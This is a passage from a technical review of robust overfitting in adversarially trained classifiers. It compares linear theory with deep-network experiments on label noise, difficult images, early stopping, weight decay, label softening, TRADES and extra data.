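In Donhauser and colleagues' classification example, where exact fitting harms robustness, the true boundary cuts through the middle of a single Gaussian cloud of inputs. Many inputs therefore lie close to the boundary, whereas few do when the inputs form well-separated clusters. This difference affects robustness even when the signal is equally strong.

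The table compares the two kinds of data for 100 correctly labelled examples in 100,000 dimensions. The signal has a root-mean-square size of about 32 in both, and the other coordinates are standard normal. The test attack is a consistent $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 5. The figures come from treating the noise vectors as exactly orthogonal.

| Training data | Margin that training maximises | Standard risk | Robust risk |
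|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | Smallest or average | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Cut cloud | Smallest | 1.8% | 23% |
| Cut cloud | Average | 1.3% | 16% |

The examples in the clusters are all about equally far from the true boundary, so maximising either margin gives nearly the same classifier. The two classifiers differ again in the cut cloud because some of its examples are near the boundary.

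Overfitting is not always harmful when some inputs lie near the boundary. Frei and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier can fit wrong labels benignly on a single cloud of inputs cut by the class boundary, if the coordinate that determines the label has a much larger variance than the others. Their result holds when this coordinate has variance $d^\rho$, with $\rho$ between 1/2 and 1, the others have variance 1, and $d$ is at least of order $n^{1/(1-\rho)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

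The theorem covers only the standard risk. But the weights are again close to a plain average, so we can estimate the effect of an attack. A consistent $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ can change a score by about $\epsilon\sqrt{d/n}/d^\rho$ times the score's typical size. This factor tends to zero as $d$ grows, so an attack of fixed size should become harmless on the cut cloud too.

The improvement is slow, though, with the bound on the excess standard risk shrinking only like $d^{-0.1}$ for $\rho=0.6$, up to logarithmic factors. For clusters, the corresponding bound of Frei and colleagues shrinks exponentially in $n\|\mu\|_2^4/d$. No theorem here compares the two kinds of data under attack with everything else equal, so the evidence for the boundary's effect comes from calculations like those in the table.

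### Signal strength, dimension and wrong labels

The signal in the example of Donhauser and colleagues is also much weaker. It has the same variance as each useless coordinate, and the example has only eight dimensions per training example. Signal strength matters in the theorems too. For clusters with no wrong labels, Wang and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $\exp(-\min(\|\mu\|_2^2,\,n\|\mu\|_2^4/d))$ on the standard risk of any method. If the signal is too weak, regularisation therefore cannot make the classifier accurate either.

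Exact fitting can still harm robustness on correctly labelled clusters when the attack is large compared with the signal. In the main simulations of Clarysse and colleagues, the attack size was two thirds of the distance from the cluster centres to the boundary. The theorem of Chen and colleagues covers only attacks that are a small fraction of that distance.

*Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) provides the best evidence on dimension and wrong labels. It studies the same kind of clusters with $d/n$ fixed and no attack. The maximum-margin classifier's error tends to zero as $n$ grows if the labels are correct, but if a fixed share are wrong, its error on correctly labelled inputs stays above a positive constant. Stopping during the first pass through the data makes this error tend to zero despite the wrong labels. The robust risk is never below the standard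 risk, so the harm remains under attack.

Moving the clusters further apart cannot remove this error. With nearly orthogonal noise vectors and 10% wrong labels, the maximum-margin classifier puts a typical new input at most about $1.3\sqrt{d/n}$ from the boundary, however large $\|\mu\|_2$ is. A stronger signal makes the wrong labels harder to fit, so the classifier must rely more on the noise. Having more dimensions per example does help, but the number needed grows with the size of the attack.

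Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and no attack. Wider networks had higher accuracy at the end of training, although the best accuracy during training hardly changed with width.

### Classification and squared error

Overfitting can look harmless when we measure classification error but not when we measure squared error. In the example with 100 training examples and 10 wrong labels, the maximum-margin weights are approximately the minimum-norm interpolator if we treat the labels as numerical responses. On a fresh input, this model predicts about 0.38 when the correct response is 1. The sign is right, so the input is classified correctly, but the squared error is about 0.39.

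But classification does not prevent the harm that Hao and Zhang found in noisy regression, where the robust risk diverges. In the earlier example with 1,000 training examples and a million weak features, an attack of size 0.1 could still change the sign of the interpolator's prediction, and so the predicted class, for about two thirds of inputs.

A more important difference between these two examples is the total variance of the useless coordinates. In the regression example, the useless part of each input has length about 1, so changing one training score by 1 takes a weight vector of length 1. In the cluster example, the noise vector has length about 316, so a weight vector of length 0.003 is enough, and memorising a wrong label gives the adversary very little extra to exploit.

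## Neural networks whose robust accuracy falls during training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and measured it in deep networks on four image datasets. Donhauser and colleagues aimed to explain this loss of robustness late in training with their linear models.

### How far robust accuracy falls

For adversarial training, Rice and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for the worst perturbation of the allowed size by repeatedly taking steps that raise the loss. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ attack could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. The robust test error fell to its minimum of 43.2% soon after the training step size dropped at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The table gives the robust test errors in percent for all four collections. SVHN contains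 photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images | $\ell_\infty$ attack, lowest | $\ell_\infty$ attack, final | $\ell_2$ attack, lowest | $\ell_2$ attack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The final errors are averages over the last five epochs. For ImageNet, the researchers continued to train networks that others had released. The final ImageNet error under $\ell_\infty$ attack fluctuated by about nine points, so it is less precise than the other figures.

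The rise in robust error did not depend on a particular step-size schedule. With smoother schedules, the error curve was smoother but still rose, and its lowest point was higher than with a sudden drop in step size. Very wide networks had lower error at both the best epoch and the end of training, but the gap between the two remained large. Widening a network and training it for longer both allow a closer fit, but only longer training increased the error.

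These figures are from 2020, but gaps of this size still occur. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) studied networks that learn to match the predictions of a robust teacher network on perturbed images. When the teacher was confident even about difficult images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended an average of 7.2 percentage points below its peak across five training methods. With a less confident teacher, the drop was only 0.5 points.

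### Wrong labels

A simple argument shows why fitting wrong labels can make any classifier vulnerable. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, consider inputs that fall into $k$ small balls of radius $\rho$. Each ball contains inputs of a single class and at least a share $p$ of the data. If each training label flips with probability $\eta$, then with

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\eta p}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

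training examples, every ball contains a mislabelled one with probability at least $1-\delta$. A classifier that fits all the labels is wrong at that example, and an adversary who can move inputs by $2\rho$ can reach it from anywhere in the ball.

For example, if ten balls each hold a tenth of the data and 1% of the labels are wrong, about 5,300 training examples are enough to make every test input vulnerable with 95% probability.

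This argument, like Peng and Yang's about spikes at noisy responses, is weak for CIFAR-10, because attacks of the usual size are far too small to turn one picture into another. Sanyal and colleagues accept that practical classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised labels alone would make them.

They also trained a network on noisy copies of two pictures, a zero and a one, with some labels flipped. When the copies varied enough, the ordinary test error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates while the error under attack rose sharply. Most successful attacks had moved inputs close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. The network fitted those examples late in training, so stopping early avoided much of the vulnerability.

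That network was trained on unattacked inputs. Adversarial training makes wrong labels harder to fit but doesn't prevent it. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST digits. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of them from the relabelled group. They take this as evidence that robust training avoids fitting some label noise. But a random label is right one time in ten, so about 8,100 of the 60,000 labels must have been wrong, and the adversarially trained network still fitted almost 90% of those.

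Enough wrong labels could cause robust overfitting, but the standard image datasets contain few. Sanyal and colleagues found some in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the adversarially trained networks they examined had not fitted any of them, so memorising these labels cannot have harmed those networks.

### Ambiguous and difficult images

Better evidence for noise as a cause of robust overfitting comes from images that networks find difficult. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, scored each training image by the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack, then removed the lowest-scoring images and trained again. On CIFAR-10, removing about 30% of the images this way eliminated robust overfitting, while removing images at random did not help. Removing the lowest-scoring 40% reduced the best robust accuracy by less than one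 percentage point.

Dong and colleagues inspected the lowest-scoring images and concluded that they are not simply mislabelled. Many look ambiguous, and they tend to lie close to the decision boundary. The linear theory predicts that such examples do harm even when their labels are correct. The experiment therefore identifies the harmful images but can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of being close to the boundary.

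Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training creates noise of its own. A perturbation can make a picture more ambiguous, but training keeps the original label. The same thing happened in the linear example, where inconsistent perturbations made 8% of the labels wrong. They derive a lower bound on the share of wrong labels that results, with the main term

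$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}.$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned label, $L$ limits how fast this probability changes with the input, and $\sigma_m$ is its smallest curvature. Larger attacks and more ambiguous images create more noise, which fits the finding that robust overfitting weakens with smaller attacks and less ambiguous images. But if every label is certain, $q=1$, the main term is zero, and the bound does not guarantee any noise.

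To test the idea, Dong and colleagues adversarially perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept their labels, and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted with perturbations of 16/255 (about 6% of the pixel range), but not with random Gaussian noise, even at 80/255. Overfitting therefore doesn't require new perturbations at every step. The contrast with random noise is weaker evidence that wrong labels cause the overfitting, because adversarial perturbations, unlike random noise, also align with features that networks use.

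They also trained for far longer than usual. A large network's robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs, as ordinary test error can when many training labels are wrong. This similarity supports the comparison with label noise. Rice and colleagues had concluded from shorter runs that robust overfitting and double descent were separate phenomena.

Lee and Chung also attribute the loss of robustness to memorised noise, but in their model the noise is in the inputs and every label is correct. Each picture consists of several patches. One patch carries a signal that determines the label, and the others are random. There are two kinds of signal, and the network can detect only one of them. Adversarial training then proceeds as follows:

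1. The network learns the signal it can detect. The pictures that contain it soon have little further effect on the weights.
2. The other pictures still have a large loss. The network can reduce it only by memorising their random patches.
3. At test time, an adversary adds a memorised pattern to a new picture, which outweighs the signal.

If the network can detect the signal in every training picture, its robust test error tends to zero. A few training pictures with the other signal are enough to keep this error at about 50% or more, even on test pictures whose signal the network can detect. By the definition used for the linear models, this is robust overfitting on noise-free data. However, the network here cannot represent the full true rule, whereas a linear classifier could.

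Lee and Chung looked for such images in CIFAR-10 by training 60 networks of each architecture and collecting the training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust epoch. There were 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the network's limits, not from corrupted data. However, the larger networks may have memorised some of the images by that point.

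In a second experiment, the researchers replaced up to 20% of the images that every network classified correctly with ones that every network got wrong. The more images they replaced, the more robustness ResNet-18 lost late in adversarial training.

### Handwritten digits without the difficult images

Donhauser and colleagues tested whether a network can lose robustness on images with almost no noise. They used the handwritten ones and threes from MNIST. To clean the data, they trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons and discarded every image that any of them took more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images. Robust test accuracy at the end of training was still significantly lower than its peak.

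This is good evidence that a network can lose robustness without wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found that networks fit mislabelled examples late, so the cleaning should have removed most of them, along with many ambiguous digits, though some may have been left. The linear simulations with consistent perturbations, by contrast, had no noise by construction.

We can learn much less from this experiment about the losses on CIFAR-10, because it uses a small network and two classes that are easy to tell apart. Donhauser and colleagues describe attacks on the test images but mention none in training, so they probably did not use adversarial training. If so, the result is more like that of Wu and Yu, whose ordinary logistic regression on zeros and ones moved its boundary closer to typical images as training continued. Picking the best epoch by its test accuracy also slightly favours early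 stopping. A comparison with uncleaned images would have shown how much the difficult ones add to the loss.

Noise therefore probably worsens robust overfitting without being its only cause. How much it contributes on realistic images is still unknown, because the experiments that remove noisy images also remove difficult ones.

### Wide networks, more data and more expressive models

According to Hou and colleagues, *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) shows theoretically that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes very wide networks less robust. This matches what Hou and colleagues proved for ordinary training on noisy responses. Lee and Chung doubt that theory for very wide networks can fully explain robustness, because it covers only networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

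Another possibility is that robust prediction is harder to learn than ordinary prediction. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that it can require much more labelled data, even in simple models, and others suggesting that it requires more expressive models.

More and colleagues also connect exact fitting to the robust generalisation gap, which is the robust test risk minus the robust training risk. Suppose the responses contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the fitted function changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. If it fits the training responses exactly, an attack of size $\epsilon$ can cause an error of at most $L\epsilon$ on each training example. No function can have a test risk below $\sigma^2$ when the test responses are noisy too. The gap is therefore at least

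$$\sigma^2-L^2\epsilon^2.$$

Without noise, this bound is never positive, so it can't explain robust overfitting on noise-free data. Even with noise, the gap may consist entirely of the unpredictable part of the test responses, in which case no other model would do better.

Sanyal and colleagues give a noise-free example in which some classifiers that fit the training data exactly are robust, even though no linear one is. The inputs lie in small discs around grid points in the plane, and a straight line can separate the two classes. For attacks above a certain size, every straight line that fits the training data has a robust error of at least 0.05%. A classifier that checks whether the coordinates of the nearest grid point add up to an odd or an even number also fits the data, and it makes no errors under somewhat larger attacks. The guaranteed difference in robust error is tiny.

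The effect was larger on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. One network learned the 100 classes and then added up its scores within each group. It was more robust than a network that learned the 20 groups directly, at every attack size tested. The finer labels probably led the network to learn more informative features.

More data and larger networks may lower the robust error throughout training, but they do not necessarily stop it from rising late in training. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues, the error rose late at every network width. When Dong and colleagues removed the difficult images, the error no longer rose late, even though the network trained on fewer images.

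### Stopping early and penalising large weights

In the linear classifier, both early stopping and a ridge penalty kept training from reaching the robust max-margin solution. In deep networks, early stopping works much better than the penalty. Rice and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attack, tuning the strength of each. The table gives robust test errors in percent. For early stopping, the final error is for the network selected using held-out images.

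| Method | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Ridge penalty (weight decay) | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

Early stopping needed only 1,000 held-out images to come within 0.2 points of the best result. But it can reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong and colleagues found that the most robust CIFAR-10 network was 5.9 points more accurate under attack than the final one but 2.2 points less accurate on unperturbed images. In the linear classifier, by contrast, training for too long raised the error both under attack and on unperturbed data.

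With weight decay, the robust error still rose by 8.8 points. Stronger weight decay could prevent the rise only by making the network badly underfit the training data. This is probably because these networks rescale the outputs of their layers to a standard size. Shrinking the weights before the rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged, and Rice and colleagues did not penalise the parameters that set the scale afterwards. Weight decay therefore can't keep the network's scores small in the way it does for a linear classifier.

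The $\ell_1$ penalty also did poorly, although it suits $\ell_\infty$ attacks in linear models. In a deep network, it applies to the weights of every layer, so it limits the network's sensitivity to each pixel much less directly.

Cutout hides a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Both reduced the late rise in robust error to between two and three points, but neither clearly outperformed early stopping. Combining these methods with early stopping did not help much.

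The link to the robust max-margin solution is looser in deep networks than in linear models. In Lee and Chung's experiments, networks with the confident teacher classified only about 96% of the perturbed training images correctly at the end of training, so their smallest robust margin was still negative. At most, the linear theory describes the direction in which training moves as the worst-fitted images increasingly dominate the loss. Early stopping limits how far training moves in this direction. The training algorithm can change the direction, which may be why sign descent avoided the late rise in the earlier MNIST comparison with gradient descent.

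### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging replaces the final weights with an average of the weights from many points in training. This smooths out fluctuations and includes weights from before the worst overfitting. In a linear classifier, though, the averaged weights eventually point in the same direction as the final weights. Averaging would therefore slow convergence to the robust max-margin solution without changing the limit.

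Weight perturbation trains against the worst small change to the weights as well as to the inputs. It favours weights around which the loss is flat. For a linear classifier, the worst weight change of length up to $\rho\|w\|_2$ lowers the score on an input $x$ by $\rho\|w\|_2\|x\|_2$, which reduces the margin by $\rho\|x\|_2$. In high dimension, all inputs have nearly the same length, so every margin shrinks by about the same amount. The classifier with the largest margin therefore stays the same, as with an $\ell_2$ attack.

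Larger weight perturbations can prevent training from reaching that classifier. In the linear example with 8,000 coordinates, the largest possible robust margin was about 0.26 and the inputs had a length of about 89. Once $\rho$ exceeds 0.26/89, or about 0.3%, no classifier can fit every example under the worst change to its weights. The weights then stay finite in length, much as they do with a ridge penalty.

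Dong and colleagues list both techniques among methods meant to improve on early stopping. They also report that their own method, which softens the labels, performed even better when they added weight averaging.

### Softening the labels

A softened label replaces certainty about one class with probabilities for several. With two classes, let $q$ be the probability of the assigned label and $m$ the robust margin multiplied by the length of the weights. The logistic loss becomes

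$$q\log(1+e^{-m})+(1-q)\log(1+e^{m}),$$

which is smallest at $m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $q=0.9$ that is about 2.2, and for $q=0.5$ it is 0. With an ordinary label, $q=1$, and a larger $m$ always lowers the loss. Softening therefore removes the reason for the weights to grow without bound, and training no longer tends towards the robust max-margin solution.

Without an attack, this is also the expected loss when each label flips with probability $1-q$. Softening therefore has a similar effect to the flipped labels in the linear experiment of Donhauser and colleagues, without making any label wrong.

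Dong and colleagues derived their softened labels from a network they had adversarially trained. They adjusted its predicted probabilities to match the labels of perturbed held-out images as well as possible, then mixed these probabilities with the original training labels. The table compares accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks.

| Labels | Accuracy at best epoch | Accuracy at last epoch |
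|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% | 41.4% |
| Softened with fixed settings | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| Softened with tuned settings | 49.1% | 48.8% |

Tuned softening improved robust accuracy at the best epoch and almost eliminated the gap, which also nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Dong and colleagues see this as support for their view that wrong labels cause robust overfitting. But softening also limits how closely the network fits difficult images whose labels are correct, so its success does not distinguish between the two explanations.

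Softening works only if the teacher is uncertain about the difficult training images. Lee and Chung measured this uncertainty as the entropy of the teacher's predictions on those images, which is at most 2.30 for ten classes. Networks trained with a teacher whose entropy was 0.06 ended with an average robust accuracy of 42.5% under PGD attack. With a teacher whose entropy was 1.88, the average was 55.0%, and the networks fitted only about 83% of the perturbed training images. The less uncertain teacher was itself more robust, with 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 57.7% for the other. A highly robust teacher can therefore be a poor choice if it gives confident answers that a smaller network can match only by memorising.

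### The TRADES loss

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on an image and on its perturbed copy. The penalty gives explicit control over the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness, but it does not prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues ran the published code to the end, the robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. PGD training of the same network, stopped early, gave a robust error of 42.3%. Much of the reported advantage of TRADES therefore came from stopping early.

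A linear classifier shows why the TRADES penalty does not solve the problem. If it fits all the perturbed data, scaling up its weights makes its predictions on the clean and perturbed copies of each image nearly certain. The ordinary loss and the penalty then both tend to zero, so the weights keep growing. The loss shrinks most slowly on the perturbed examples with the smallest margins, so TRADES should approach the same robust max-margin solution as ordinary adversarial training.

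In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong and colleagues had to remove about 50% of the CIFAR-10 images before robust overfitting disappeared with TRADES, compared with 30% for PGD training.

### Extra and synthetic images

Extra data was the only method in the comparison by Rice and colleagues that clearly improved on early stopping alone. They added 500,000 unlabelled images and used an ordinary classifier to label them, which reduced the lowest robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%. Robust error averaged 47.1% at the end of training. They attribute the gap between these last two figures mainly to large fluctuations between epochs, so selecting a good epoch on held-out images was still worthwhile.

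Synthetic images can also help. One teacher in Lee and Chung's list, a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained with 100 million images from a generative model, reaches 58.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same type of network reached 47.4% at its best epoch in the experiment with original labels above. The training probably differed in other ways too, so the extra images may not account for the whole improvement.

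More data does not by itself stop training from maximising the smallest margin. If the network can still fit every perturbed image, the robust max-margin solution still exists, but it should be closer to the true rule because more examples constrain it. The improvement can be slow, as it was for the maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifier of Stojanovic and colleagues. With enough data, a network of fixed size can no longer fit every perturbed image, so the robust max-margin solution no longer exists.
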